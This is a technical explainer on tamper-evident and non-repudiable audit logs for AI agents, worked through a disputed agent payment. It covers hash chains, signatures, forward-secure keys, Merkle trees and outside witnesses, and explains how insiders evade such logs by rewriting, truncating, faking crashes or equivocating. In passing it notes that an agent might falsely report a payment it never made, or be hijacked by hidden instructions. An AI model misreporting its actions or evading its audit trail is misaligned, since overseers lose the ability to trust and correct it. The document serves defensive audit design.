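# Tamper-Evident and Non-Repudiable Audit Trails for AI Agents: What Each Property Requires

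## What an agent's audit trail records and who may dispute it

An AI agent's audit trail records what people told the agent, what they allowed it to do, what it did and what resulted. An organisation keeps the trail so that others, such as an auditor, a customer or a court, can check it later. Agents send emails, change files and pay bills on people's behalf, and after a bad outcome the people involved may disagree about who asked for what.

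Two properties determine how useful a trail is in such a disagreement. Tamper-evidence means that a person who checks the trail can detect if existing records were changed, removed or reordered. Non-repudiation means that if a party later denies a record, someone can disprove the denial to a third party who trusts neither side. A trail can have one without the other, and they depend on different arrangements of keys, software and organisations.

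### How a governed agent works

A language model by itself only produces text. It becomes an agent when developers give it tools, which are functions it can call in other software, such as a search, a database query or a bank transfer. In a governed agent, every tool call must pass permission and policy checks before it takes effect.

An agent works in a loop. A user gives an instruction, and the model responds with a proposed tool call: the tool's name and its arguments, such as a payee and an amount. A gateway, a separate program between the model and the tools, intercepts the call and checks it against the policy of the operator, the organisation that runs the agent. The gateway allows the call, blocks it or holds it until a human decides. If the call is allowed, the tool runs and returns its result to the model, which proposes another call or reports to the user. *A Five-Plane Reference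 Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) proposes a check that can also change a call's arguments, narrow the agent's permissions or roll back an effect.

A gateway is a natural place to make records, since each proposed call reaches it before the call runs. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports on a gateway named Aegis, which scans the text in a call's arguments for signs of risk, applies the policy and writes a signed record of the outcome. Across 1,000 consecutive calls, it added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, while a model typically takes between 1 and 30 seconds to respond, so the delay is little reason to go without a record. Full coverage is harder to achieve, and Aegis records which component made the call but not the full chain of instructions that led to it.

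### How audit evidence differs from a debugging log

Programmers write debugging logs for themselves. Tallam describes a typical entry as loosely structured text that appears wherever a programmer thought to add a line, with no guarantee that it is complete, consistent or protected from alteration. An audit record is for someone else, who may need to check months later what authority lay behind an action. The record Tallam describes has fixed fields for the decision, the policy clauses behind it, the response of each enforcing system, the identifiers of related records and a cryptographic seal. It also names the whole chain of people and agents through which authority passed, which Tallam calls the composite principal.

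Approvals are the part most often missing from technical logs. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) therefore defines an audit trail as a chronological, tamper-evident record that links technical events to approvals and waivers. The paper gives the hypothetical example of a bank whose mortgage chatbot steers a customer towards an unsuitable product. Months later, the bank's reviewers need to know which model version and prompt templates were in use and who approved them. In many organisations, this information is scattered across experiment trackers, configuration files and email threads.

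A log can record an action without enough detail to reconstruct it. Nian and colleagues give the example of a log that notes a database call but omits the query and the data that came back. They also prove that if a policy depends on a field that no relevant record contains, nobody can decide from the log whether the agent complied, however many other events the log holds.

Current drafts allow this failure. One draft on agent authorization at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet, sets minimum audit fields that include the agent's identifier, the person it acts for, the tool, the requested action, the decision and the time. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, points out that these fields omit the arguments that determine an action's effect, such as the recipient of an email. For a payment, the missing argument could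 be the amount.

### A disputed payment

Consider a purchasing agent that leaves five records of one transaction.

| Record | Event | Who observes it directly |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | The user tells the agent to pay invoices of up to 5,000 euros | The user's software and the operator's chat interface |
| R2 | The agent proposes to pay an invoice of 4,800 euros | The agent's software |
| R3 | The policy gateway compares 4,800 with the limit and allows the payment | The gateway |
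| R4 | The payment service executes the payment | The payment service |
| R5 | The agent reports back that it has paid | The agent's software and the user's software |

The user later says the limit was 500 euros. If that is true, the agent had no authority to pay, and the operator probably bears the loss.

Each party could gain from a false record or a false denial. A user who did set the limit at 5,000 can deny R1 to escape an unwelcome bill. An operator whose interface misread "500" can add a zero to R1 so that the error looks like the user's. If the operator also runs the gateway, it can change R3 to match. The payment service, the outside company that the agent calls, might deny receiving a request it failed to carry out, or alter the amount in R4 after paying the wrong sum.

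The agent owns nothing and pays no damages, but it can still produce a false record, for example by reporting a payment that never went through. An attacker who hijacks the agent with hidden instructions also has a motive to keep the hijack out of the trail.

Three further roles concern the records. The recorder is the component that observes an action and writes the record of it. Its developers may prefer that a faulty check leave no trace. The keeper stores the log and answers requests for it. A keeper that has lost records may want to hide the loss, and it may also want to delete records for a paying customer. A consumer, such as an insurer or auditor, reads and checks the records. An insurer facing a claim gains if it can reject a sound record, and an auditor paid by the operator may gain by overlooking a gap.

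One organisation often fills all these roles. The operator runs the recorder, keeps the log and chooses what the auditor receives. An IETF draft proposal on agent execution records objects to this arrangement because operators can change the logs they control and no third party attests to the contents. The IETF's *Agent Auditing Architecture* (2026), also a draft, defines its own acting roles.

### Hashes, authentication codes and signatures

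Three cryptographic tools appear in almost every scheme for protecting an audit trail. They differ in who holds a secret key, and that difference matters a great deal in the payment dispute.

A hash function takes data of any length and returns a short value of fixed length, called a hash. Anyone can compute it, and the same input always gives the same hash. Aegis uses SHA-256, which returns 256 bits. A good hash function is collision-resistant, which means that nobody can feasibly find two different inputs with the same hash. For SHA-256, the best general search would take about 2^128 attempts, far more than all the world's computers could make. H(R1) denotes the hash of the first record, R1. If somebody changes "5,000" to "500" in R1, the new hash will bear no resemblance to the old one, so a person who noted H(R1) on the day can recognise an altered copy without having stored R1.

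Because the hash function needs no secret, an operator that edits R1 can also compute the new hash and overwrite the old one. A hash protects a record only if the checker gets the hash from a place the editor could not alter. In a hash chain, each record contains the hash of the one before it, which extends the same check to the whole sequence.

A message authentication code adds a secret key k that two parties share, in this example the user's software and the operator. The user's software computes a short tag, t = MAC(k, R1), and sends it with the record. The operator recomputes the tag with its own copy of k. If the two tags match, the operator knows that the record came from a holder of k and that nobody without k changed it on the way.

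That may convince the operator but not a judge. The user and the operator can both make valid tags, so the user can claim that the operator wrote "5,000" and computed the tag itself. The judge cannot tell from the tag which of them made it. Even to check the tag, the judge must obtain k or trust someone who has it.

A digital signature uses two keys: a private key that the signer keeps secret and a matching public key that the signer publishes. Signing R1 produces s = Sign(private key, R1), and anyone can run Verify(public key, R1, s) to check it. Without the private key, nobody can feasibly make a signature that passes this check. In Tallam's architecture, the component that decides on each action signs the record of its decision, and an auditor checks the signature with that component's public key.

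Nian and colleagues rank the protection of records on four levels, from lowest to highest: none, append-only storage, hash chains and signatures. They put signatures highest because a third party can verify them without relying on the system that made the record. The ranking is reasonable as a measure of integrity, but it does not consider whose signature it is. If the operator signs R1 with its own key, the signature shows a court that the operator stands behind the figure of 5,000, but not what the user typed. A valid signature from the user's key shows only that somebody with access to that key signed those exact bytes, not that the user signed them or understood the instruction.

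### What would settle the dispute

R2 to R5 cannot show whether the user set the limit at 5,000 or typed 500 and the operator's interface stored 5,000. In either case, the gateway would have compared 4,800 with the stored figure and allowed the payment, so these four records would be identical. Zhao proves that when two possible histories leave identical records and a claim is true in only one of them, any sound method of reading those records must return "undecidable". R4 comes from an outside company and is probably the most reliable of the five records, but it records that the money left, which neither side disputes.

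The answer has to come from evidence about R1. If an outside party received H(R1) before the payment and the hash still matches, the operator did not add the zero afterwards, but might still have stored the wrong figure at the start. As already explained, a tag under a shared key can't settle which account is true. A signature from the user's own key, over an instruction that includes the figure of 5,000, is much stronger evidence because the operator could not have made it. To dispute it, the user would have to argue that somebody else used the key, that the screen displayed a different number, or that the operator omitted from the log a second signed instruction that lowered the limit to 500.

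Zhao works through a similar case, constructed for teaching, in which a firm says that a person approves every external email its agent sends. Before an email goes out, the firm's policy requires a signed-in person to approve a grant on an authorization server, which is a permission that names the recipient and the hash of the attachment. For one email, the records match. The server logged the approval at 10:02:11, and the mail gateway logged delivery at 10:02:15 to the same recipient with the same hash. For another, the agent's chat interface logged a confirmation under the user's account, but the server's log, which is complete for the period, has no grant. This email contradicts the firm's claim, because a logged confirmation shows only that something happened in an interface that the agent's own side controls.

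R1 is a line in the operator's chat log, so it is more like that confirmation than the grant. Zhao's remedy partly applies here. The authorization server in the email case belongs to the same company as the agent, but a different team runs it. That separation may satisfy an auditor who suspects the agent's team, but a user who suspects the whole company will want a record that the company could not have written.

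The parties could also have much of the argument in advance. Zhao asks them to fix four things before anyone looks at the records: the policy and its version, the actions and period in question, the records and who wrote them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. For the purchasing agent, the policy could require each payment to fall within the latest limit the user had signed before it. A larger payment would be a violation, and if no signed limit survived, the verdict would be "undecidable". Legal liability would be a separate question whatever the verdict.

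### What the rules ask for

The European Union's AI Act requires much less than this. According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, a high-risk AI system must be technically able to record events automatically over its lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system once it is in use. For remote biometric identification, the minimum contents include the start and end of each use and the identity of the people who verified the results. The article does not prescribe hashes, signatures or other cryptography. It also does not cover every agent. Zhao notes that an agent's status as high-risk depends on its use or on the product it belongs to.

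The duty does not apply yet. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the rules for high-risk systems take effect on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and on 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in regulated products covered by Annex I. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) set these later dates, and its preamble gives delays in preparing technical standards as one reason for amending the Act. One European standard still in draft is CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), which covers logging and includes a clause on log protection.

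The 2026 Singapore Consensus, the product of an international meeting on AI safety research, goes further than Article 12 but has no legal force. One of its ten principles for managing the risks of agents is auditability, which means that authorised parties must be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions during execution and afterwards. Under its guidance, organisations that deploy agents should configure tamper-evidence and protect their logs. The principle does not require proof that a particular user gave a particular instruction. An operator could satisfy the wording of Article 12 with a database table that its own staff can edit. Making that table tamper-evident could satisfy the Singapore principle, but it still would not show whether the user typed 500 or 5,000.

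## Tamper-evidence: detecting changes to records already written

An operator's staff may still be able to edit every row of a tamper-evident log, but they can't do so unnoticed.

An exact definition has to state what the checker holds. Suppose the checker has a commitment, a short value c computed from the log at time t. The log is tamper-evident up to t if nobody can feasibly produce a different sequence of records that passes the check against c. In some schemes the checker holds a secret key instead. Either way, the guarantee does not cover records written after t, and a record that was false when written will pass.

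Tamper-resistance is the more ambitious aim of preventing changes. Crosby and Wallach, in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, call this impractical when an untrusted party holds the records. Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, note that cryptography can reveal a deletion but only hardware can prevent one. They suggest write-once storage, such as a recordable CD or a paper printout.

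Write-once storage alone does not provide tamper-evidence. An insider can burn a new disc with a different amount in R3 and throw the old one away, and an auditor who sees only the new disc has nothing to compare it with. Speed is another drawback. In *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging*, Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues (2025) describe hardware systems that make the computer wait until each event has reached storage that nobody can rewrite. They consider these systems impractical for general-purpose and cloud machines.

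### A hash chain over the payment

The simplest tamper-evident structure is a hash chain. Let h0 be a fixed starting value, such as 256 zero bits, and let ‖ mean joining two strings end to end. For the purchasing agent's five records, the recorder computes:

- h1 = H(h0 ‖ R1)
- h2 = H(h1 ‖ R2)
- h3 = H(h2 ‖ R3)
- h4 = H(h3 ‖ R4)
- h5 = H(h4 ‖ R5)

The log stores each record beside its hash. The last hash, h5, is the head of the chain, and it depends on every bit of all five records.

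Suppose somebody alters R3 to R3′ by changing the amount from 4,800 to 480, which would bring the payment within a limit of 500. A checker recomputes the hashes in order and compares each with the stored one.

| What the editor replaces | First check that fails |
|---|---|
| R3 | H(h2 ‖ R3′) does not equal the stored h3 |
| R3 and h3 | H(h3′ ‖ R4) does not equal the stored h4 |
| R3, h3 and h4 | H(h4′ ‖ R5) does not equal the stored h5 |
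| R3, h3, h4 and h5 | None, unless the checker has the old h5 from elsewhere |

Deleting R3 or swapping it with R4 also causes a mismatch. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes an authorization service for AI agents whose audit log has this form. Its verification function reports the first break in the chain and whether it is a gap in the sequence numbers, a wrong predecessor hash, or a row that no longer matches its own hash.

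All of this relies on h5 matching only one sequence of records. Kao (2026), in *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows*, proves that it does for records of a fixed size. Suppose two different sequences of five records end in the same hash, and we compare them backwards from the end. As long as the inputs to the hash are the same in both, the previous hashes are also equal and we can move back a step. Since the sequences differ somewhere, we eventually reach two different inputs with the same hash, a collision that nobody can feasibly find for SHA-256. Sequences of different lengths could also end in the same hash if one of them contained a hash equal to the all-zero starting value, but nobody can feasibly arrange that either.

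Tamper-evidence also depends on how a system turns a record into bytes before hashing it. If the system joins the fields without a separator, the payee "Acme" and the amount "4800" produce the same hash input as the payee "Acme4" and the amount "800", so the chain would not reveal a change from one payment to the other. *aiAuthZ* encodes each row in one standard form of JSON, a text format that labels and separates the fields.

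### Recomputing the chain from R3 onward

In the last row of the table, which is the serious case, an editor who can write to the whole log computes h3′ = H(h2 ‖ R3′), h4′ = H(h3′ ‖ R4) and h5′ = H(h4′ ‖ R5), and overwrites the three stored hashes. Every check inside the log then passes. R4 still shows a payment of 4,800, so a careful editor would change that too before computing h4′. The editor needs no secret key, and an ordinary computer would take only a few seconds to recompute the hashes of a million later records.

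Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson (2026) acknowledge this weakness in *BioFirewall*, their system that screens AI-generated plans for genome editing and keeps a hash-chained log of its decisions. In the released version, the same administrator controls the log and the program that verifies it. They conclude that the chain reveals accidental corruption and tampering by people without special access, but not a rewrite by someone with full control. *aiAuthZ* has the same limit. A user who suspects the operator therefore gains nothing from an unkeyed chain stored only in the operator's database. To make a rewrite detectable, someone outside the operator must hold an earlier head of the chain. This is the purpose of anchoring, which the next section covers.

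A secret key closes part of the gap. *Safety Does Not Compose* (2026), a paper on autonomous agents, replaces each hash with an authentication code: h(j) = HMAC(k, j ‖ R(j) ‖ h(j−1)), where HMAC is a standard way to build such codes from a hash function. To escape detection, an editor without k must supply a valid code at the earliest altered position, for an input that the honest system never authenticated. Anyone who could do that could forge authentication codes in general, and the proof assumes that nobody can.

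But the machine that writes the log needs k for every new record, so an attacker who takes over the machine gets k and can rewrite the entire log.

### Keys that the machine uses once and destroys

Schneier and Kelsey designed a scheme for this situation in the 1990s, and its journal version is *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (1999). An untrusted machine, U, writes the log, and an attacker may take it over at some point. U has only occasional contact with a trusted machine, T. The two share a secret starting key, A(0). To write entry j, U takes these steps:

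1. It derives an encryption key K(j) from A(j) and the entry's type, and encrypts the record with K(j).
2. It extends the hash chain: Y(j) = H(Y(j−1), encrypted record, type).
3. It computes a tag on the new chain value: Z(j) = MAC(A(j), Y(j)).
4. It computes the next key, A(j+1) = H(A(j)), and erases A(j) and K(j).

The full scheme adds a different fixed label to the hash in step 1 and the hash in step 4. Because K(j) doesn't reveal A(j), T can give a reader the key to one entry without letting that reader alter any entry.

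Suppose entry 0 is a start-up record and R1 to R5 are entries 1 to 5. An attacker who takes over U after R5 finds the key A(6) in U's memory. To change R3 unnoticed, the attacker must compute a new tag Z(3), which requires A(3). Each key is a hash of the one before, so recovering A(3) from A(6) is infeasible. The attacker can recompute Y(3), Y(4) and Y(5), which need no key, but the old tags will no longer match them. T still has A(0), so it hashes forward to A(3), recomputes the tag for entry 3 and finds the mismatch.

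The scheme depends on U deleting the key beyond recovery in step 4. If the attacker arrives after U has written R5 but before U has erased A(5), R5 is still open to change. Whether U can delete a key beyond recovery may be doubtful on a cloud machine whose host saves snapshots of its memory.

U must also commit to the key A(0) before it relies on the log. It sends A(0) to T in a signed and encrypted message, and T sends back a signed reply. From then on, U must be able to give T a valid log. Without this exchange, an attacker could delete the whole log and pretend that U had never started one.

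This protection is called forward integrity, which means that an attacker who takes over a machine cannot alter entries written before the takeover without being detected. Ma and Tsudik, in *A New Approach to Secure Logging*, credit Bellare and Yee with first defining it for audit logs. Like Schneier and Kelsey's scheme, Bellare and Yee's changes its keys over time and tags the entries, but it relies on index numbers rather than a hash chain to fix their order.

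Checking takes longer as the log grows because a checker who starts from A(0) must derive every key up to the entry in question (*Lightweight Tamper-Evident Log Integrity Verification for IoT Edge Environments*, 2026). This adds little time for an agent's log, since a laptop can compute a million short hashes in about a second.

Verifying only the last tag can miss changes to earlier records. Schneier and Kelsey allow this shortcut for a reader who has a copy of the log but no keys. The reader checks the chain values and sends the last Y and Z to T, on the assumption that a valid tag on the last chain value authenticates everything before it. Ma and Tsudik show that this assumption fails once an attacker controls U. An attacker who holds A(6) can change R3, recompute Y(3) to Y(5) and write a sixth entry with a valid tag. The reader's check then passes. T discovers the change only when it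 has the full log and checks the tags one by one, starting with those before the break-in.

### Cutting off the end of a log

If an attacker deletes R4 and R5, the remaining three records still form a valid chain with valid tags, because every prefix of a valid chain is also valid. An auditor would see a payment that the gateway allowed and nobody carried out. This is called a truncation attack, and it is useful to intruders because the newest entries are most likely to show how they got in.

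In Schneier and Kelsey's scheme, the logging machine, U, ends each log with a closing record and then erases the last key, so nobody can later cut the log short and forge a new closing record. This protects a finished log, but an agent that runs continuously may keep its log open for months. Schneier and Kelsey expected the trusted machine, T, to detect missing entries the next time U made contact. Ma and Tsudik object that T can do this only if it has the expected number of entries. U could write entries at a fixed rate so that T could calculate that number from the elapsed time, but most logs record events as they happen, and filler entries waste storage.

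A more practical remedy is to store the number of entries outside the log. Ali and colleagues' verifier accepts a head hash and an entry count from a separate source. If that source gives a count of five and the log has only three entries, the verifier rejects the log. Someone could still delete entries written after the last count without being detected.

Ma and Tsudik propose a single running tag. After each entry, U combines the entry's tag with the running tag, then erases the entry's tag and the old running tag. An attacker who arrives after R5 finds only the running tag for all five entries and cannot use it to compute the one for R1 to R3. However, a checker must verify the whole log to verify one record, and a failed check does not show which record is wrong. U can avoid this by keeping each entry's tag, but an attacker can then combine the early tags into a valid running tag for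 a shorter log, unless the scheme has further protection.

Some versions of this idea use digital signatures instead of shared-key tags, so that anyone can verify the log. In *Attacks on Secure Logging Schemes*, Hartung (2017) broke two of them, along with a third logging scheme from other researchers. All three had published security proofs, and Hartung found the errors in those proofs. An operator should probably choose a scheme that has survived some years of attempts to break it.

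### Crashes as cover

A power failure can also remove the end of a log, because computers hold recent writes in a temporary cache before saving them to disk, and a crash wipes the cache. In *Secure Logging with Crash Tolerance*, Blass and Noubir (2017) showed that an attacker can exploit this by deleting entries and then crashing the machine, which leaves the log looking just as it would after a real failure. They found that earlier schemes with forward integrity were vulnerable to this crash attack.

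A running tag doesn't solve the problem, because an accidental crash can damage the tag too. Avizheh, Safavi-Naini and Li (2019) explain in *Secure Logging with Security against Adaptive Crash Attack* that the operating system may delete an old value before it has written the new one, so a crash can leave neither value. An auditor therefore has to tolerate some damage near the end of the log. If the cache holds up to 100 entries, the last 100 entries in the file are unreliable, and up to 100 later entries may be missing. The purchasing agent leaves five records per payment, so an attacker could remove all the records of 20 payments and blame a crash.

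Blass and Noubir's own scheme, SLiC, encrypts each entry and writes it to a position in the file that looks random, so an attacker who breaks in cannot tell which positions hold the newest entries. This protection fails against an insider who can compare the file before and after each event to see where the entries went. Searching is also slow, because a reader has to decrypt and reorder the file first.

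Avizheh and colleagues leave the records in readable order and use two keys, one that changes with every entry and one that changes at random moments. An attacker who tries to return the log to an earlier state may unknowingly go back past one of those moments, and then lacks the second key for that state. This makes the attack less likely to succeed but doesn't rule it out. The scheme also depends on a small protected memory that the attacker cannot read before taking over the machine. Avizheh and colleagues show that without such an assumption, no scheme can resist an attacker who watches the log as it grows.

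### Sealing records fast enough

Any of these schemes is fast enough for a gateway that handles a tool call every few seconds. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a logging system for agents that use tools, has a target overhead of less than a millisecond per event. Keeping up is harder for the operating system beneath the agent. It can log every system call, which is a program's request to open a file, start a process or use the network, and a busy machine may make many thousands of these a second.

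Many loggers queue new entries and tag them later, which gives attackers an opportunity to tamper. An intruder's actions are logged before the intruder has full control of the machine, but if the intruder gains control while those entries are still waiting for their tags, the intruder can alter them.

Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues built Nitro, which tags each event inside the kernel, the core of the operating system, before the record enters that queue. It uses eBPF, a Linux facility that runs small, restricted programs in the kernel without rebuilding it. Each processor core has its own key and running tag, so no core has to wait for another. At intervals, Nitro saves an encrypted copy of the running tag, which helps an auditor find roughly where a change occurred. Without the encryption, an attacker who found an old tag could put it back and cut the log to match.

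Zhao and colleagues compared Nitro with QuickLog2, the best-performing earlier tamper-evident system, in seven stress tests. QuickLog2 lost between 31% and 98% of its log data, while Nitro lost at most about 2%. eAudit, a fast logger with no cryptographic protection, lost up to 5%. Nitro's overhead was 10 to 25 times lower than that of earlier systems under stress, and 2 to 10 times lower on ordinary work such as web browsing. Earlier systems lost so much data partly because they were built by adding cryptography to a standard Linux logger that discards entries when overloaded.

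A logger that loses half its entries is of little use to an auditor, even if its cryptography is sound. When the logger drops an entry before tagging it, the rest of the log still verifies and nobody notices the gap. Dropping an entry after tagging makes the check fail, as it would if someone had tampered with the log.

A variant called Nitro-R reduces the overhead by a further 34% on average. It discards an event before tagging if the same process made the same system call with the same arguments within the past second. This may be reasonable for repeated file reads, but it would be a mistake for an agent's tool calls, because two identical calls within a second could be two payments.

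### Trees that prove a log has only grown

Forward integrity depends on the machine being trustworthy until an attacker compromises it. The user in the payment dispute suspects the operator, which may have controlled the machine and its keys from the start. In Crosby and Wallach's design, an untrusted logger keeps the log, clients submit events to it, and auditors check its behaviour. At least one auditor must be honest.

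Each time the logger adds an event, it signs and publishes a commitment to the whole log so far. The commitment C(j) covers events 0 to j. Auditors can demand two kinds of proof. A membership proof shows that a given event is at position i in the log that C(j) covers. An incremental proof shows that an earlier commitment C(j) and a later one C(k) cover the same events from 0 to j.

Crosby and Wallach define tamper-evidence by what a logger's proofs must show. If the logger supplies a valid incremental proof between commitments C(j) and C(k), and valid membership proofs for position i under both, where i is no later than j, then the two membership proofs must show the same event. The logger therefore cannot present R3 with 4,800 under one commitment and 480 under the other, and also prove that the commitments are consistent.

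A hash chain could support both kinds of proof, but the logger would have to send the auditor every record in between. A Merkle tree makes the proofs short. For the first four records, R1 to R4, the logger computes the hashes a, b, c and d. It then hashes these in pairs, p = H(a ‖ b) and q = H(c ‖ d), and hashes the results to get the root, r = H(p ‖ q). To prove that R3 is in the tree, the logger sends R3, d and p. The auditor computes c = H(R3) and q = H(c ‖ d), and checks that H(p ‖ q) equals r.

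Crosby and Wallach call their growing Merkle tree a history tree. *Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients* (2019) describes a similar tree. Adding R5, with hash e, gives it a new root s = H(r ‖ e). An auditor who noted r earlier needs only e to check this equation, and then knows that the five-record log begins with the same four records. If the operator has since changed R3, the root of the first four records is no longer r, and the operator would have to find a hash collision to pass the check.

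Membership proofs stay short as the log grows. Since 2^20 is 1,048,576, a tree over one million records has 20 levels, and a proof needs one hash per level, or 20 × 32 = 640 bytes with SHA-256. In a hash chain of the same length, connecting the first record to the head would take about 32 MB of hashes alone.

Crosby and Wallach tested a working version on a log of 80 million events, made by replaying four million events from their department's servers 20 times. A proof for a randomly chosen event took about 3 KB. A hash chain would have needed an 800 MB trace, since on average 40 million hashes of 20 bytes each lie between a random event and the end of the log. The 3 KB proof is larger than its hashes alone, partly because each node in their tree also carries 20 bytes of searchable labels.

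The history tree program added 1,750 events a second on one core of a long-outdated desktop processor. Digital signatures took 83% of the time, and the rate would rise to 10,500 events a second if other processors did the signing. The servers that generated the events had produced only about ten a second, so a history tree should be fast enough for almost all operators of agents.

Short proofs help detect tampering only if someone asks for them. Crosby and Wallach write, "Tamper-evidence requires auditing." If the logger knows that no auditor will ever examine a particular commitment, it can change the events covered by that commitment without risk, and by their definition the log is then not tamper-evident. Clients must therefore promptly pass the commitments they receive to an auditor. Auditors must also compare commitments with each other, because a logger could show different people different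 histories, which the next section covers.

Auditors may check a random sample to save effort, and Crosby and Wallach note that a logger who tampers regularly will almost certainly get caught. A single change is much more likely to go undetected. If auditors examine 5% of commitments, a logger who tampers once escapes detection with probability 95%, while one who tampers 50 times, each time behind a different commitment, escapes with probability 0.95^50, or about 8%. A user who cares about one instruction should therefore obtain the commitment that covers it and later demand proofs that can be checked against that commitment, instead of relying on the auditors' sample.

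### Erasing personal data without breaking the chain

An agent's instructions often contain names, addresses and account details. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to have such data erased in certain circumstances. Erasure seems impossible in an append-only log, since deleting R1 would break every later link.

*Faults and Pitfalls in Implementing the Right to be Forgotten* (2026) reports that Belgian regulators reprimanded an organisation in 2022 for storing too much information about erasure requests in its logs. The paper advises organisations to log only what is essential, keep erased data out of logs and set an expiry date for old ones.

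The usual technical solution is to chain only hashes and store the content separately in encrypted form. To erase a record, the operator destroys the content or its key. The hash stays in the chain, so every link still verifies. In *aiAuthZ*, the chain covers digests and decisions, and a clean-up process clears the encrypted content once its retention period has passed. The process also marks the row as redacted and adds an entry recording the redaction. *Mandato* (2026), a system that checks agents' actions against signed mandates, puts only hashes of sensitive arguments in its log from the start, so the operator can disclose an argument later without storing them in bulk.

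In Schneier and Kelsey's scheme, K(3) is derived from A(3), which is derived from A(0). Destroying K(3) therefore erases nothing while T still has A(0), and if T destroyed A(0), nobody could check the tags. A system that must erase individual records needs a separate random key for each one, independent of the keys that protect the chain. To erase a record, it must destroy that record's key and every backup of it.

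Hashes can leak content as well. If the log contains a plain hash of the user's spending limit, anyone can hash every whole number of euros up to 10,000 in a fraction of a second and see which one matches. To prevent this, the recorder can add a long random number to the content before hashing and destroy that number along with the key.

Even after redaction, the rest of the row survives. In *aiAuthZ*, the fact and outcome of every decision remain provable, which is what an auditor wants. But a series of rows showing the same user identifier and tool at regular times may still reveal a lot about a person. *Federated Sovereign Transport Protocol (FSTP)* (2026), which also deletes content and keeps its hash, leaves open whether this satisfies Article 17 of the GDPR or similar laws elsewhere, so an operator shouldn't assume that it does.

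Crosby and Wallach describe how to remove old events altogether. Each node of their tree can carry a label summarising the events below it, such as whether any is marked important. The logger deletes a branch with no important events, keeps its top hash and label, and can then prove to an auditor that it deleted only what the agreed rule allowed. In one test, this removed 98% of the events and 95% of the tree's nodes. Auditors have to finish any checks that depend on a branch before the logger deletes it. The method also needs storage that permits deletion, so an operator that has written readable personal data to write-once discs can erase it only by destroying the discs.

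Erasure can also remove the evidence needed to settle a dispute. After the operator destroys the key to R1, the chain still verifies, but nobody can read from the operator's log whether the limit was 500 or 5,000. A user can prove which it was only if they kept a copy of R1 and its random number, which can be checked against the surviving hash. An operator that expects to lose the dispute therefore has a reason to erase the record early. If the chain records each redaction, as it does in *aiAuthZ*, an auditor can at least compare the redaction's date with the agreed retention period and the date of the complaint.

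## Outside witnesses that hold the log's keeper to one history

An operator that keeps a hash chain to itself can recompute it after any change to the log. Brian Kuan, who wrote *halo-record*, a small open-source logger for AI agents, acknowledges that an operator can do this after deleting records, but he still writes that such a chain proves nobody edited one.

The general remedy is anchoring, in which the operator periodically deposits a hash of the log with a party or system it does not control. This exposes a later rewrite. But an operator can also deceive people without rewriting anything, by keeping two logs from the start.

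### One log for the user, another for the auditor

Equivocation means showing different people different versions of the same log, each internally consistent. Suppose the user in the payment dispute did type 500. R1 gives the limit as 500 in the operator's log A and 5,000 in its log B, and R2 to R5 are the same in both. The operator builds a Merkle tree over each log and signs both roots.

The user asks for proof that their instruction is on record. The operator sends R1 from log A with three hashes and A's signed root, and the proof is valid. The auditor downloads all of log B, finds a payment of 4,800 within a limit of 5,000, and confirms that the hashes lead to B's signed root. As the agent keeps working, the operator adds each new record to both logs and can prove to either person that their log has only grown. Meiklejohn, Kalinnikov and colleagues (2020) point out in *Think Global, Act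 Local* that a server can always do this to clients who talk only to it, by keeping a separate log for each client and performing every operation on that log honestly.

The user and the auditor would discover the deception by comparing roots, because the operator has signed two different roots for the same five records. *Efficient Gossip Protocols for Verifying the Consistency of Certificate Logs* (2015) calls such a pair strong evidence of misbehaviour, which anyone who receives it can recognise. The comparison is harder if the user's root covers five records and the auditor's covers 900, because honest roots would differ too. They then need a proof from the operator that the longer log extends the shorter one. The operator cannot produce this proof, but it can say that its server is down, and a missing proof is weaker evidence than two contradictory signed roots.

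An attacker who steals an honest operator's signing key can equivocate by showing a false log to chosen victims without the operator's knowledge, according to *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning* (2015). A second log adds little protection if the same group runs both, a problem that *Software Distribution Transparency and Auditability* (2017) describes for software updates.

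Most users will never have direct contact with the auditor, so they need a common point of comparison. Five arrangements can fully or partly provide one. The table draws partly on a comparison in *Agent Flight Recorder*.

| Arrangement | What the checker must trust | Who can verify | What the parties must agree on first |
|---|---|---|---|
| A witness that stores a record count and hash | The witness, to keep the values and not collude with the operator | Anyone the witness answers | The witness |
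| Several witnesses that countersign the log | That enough of them are honest | Anyone with their public keys and the proof | The list of witnesses and how many must sign |
| A timestamping authority | The authority's key and clock | Anyone with its certificate | The authority |
| A transparency log | The log's keeper, unless others check it | Anyone with the log's public key and the proof | The log |
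| A public blockchain | That the chain stays available and its old entries stay fixed | Anyone with the record and the proof | The operator's address on the chain |

### A witness that stores two numbers

Kuan's logger can send a witness the number of records and the hash at the head of the chain, here 5 and h5. An auditor can use these values to detect a rewritten or shortened log, as Ali and colleagues' verifier does. The witness receives no record contents, so the operator gives up little privacy.

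Anyone can run such a witness, but one that the operator runs proves nothing to a customer. According to Help Net Security's *Halo-record*, Kuan intends to fund the project with a hosted witness service. If agent vendors pay for it, the service will have the same conflict of interest as an auditor whom the operator pays.

A witnessed count of five shows only that five records existed at that moment, though Kuan describes the witness as proof of completeness. The count doesn't include any action the logger never recorded. A stored hash doesn't rule out equivocation either, because the operator could deposit log A's head with a witness the user trusts and log B's head with one the auditor trusts. Even a single witness can't verify that a new head extends the old one if it only stores what it receives.

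### Witnesses that countersign the log

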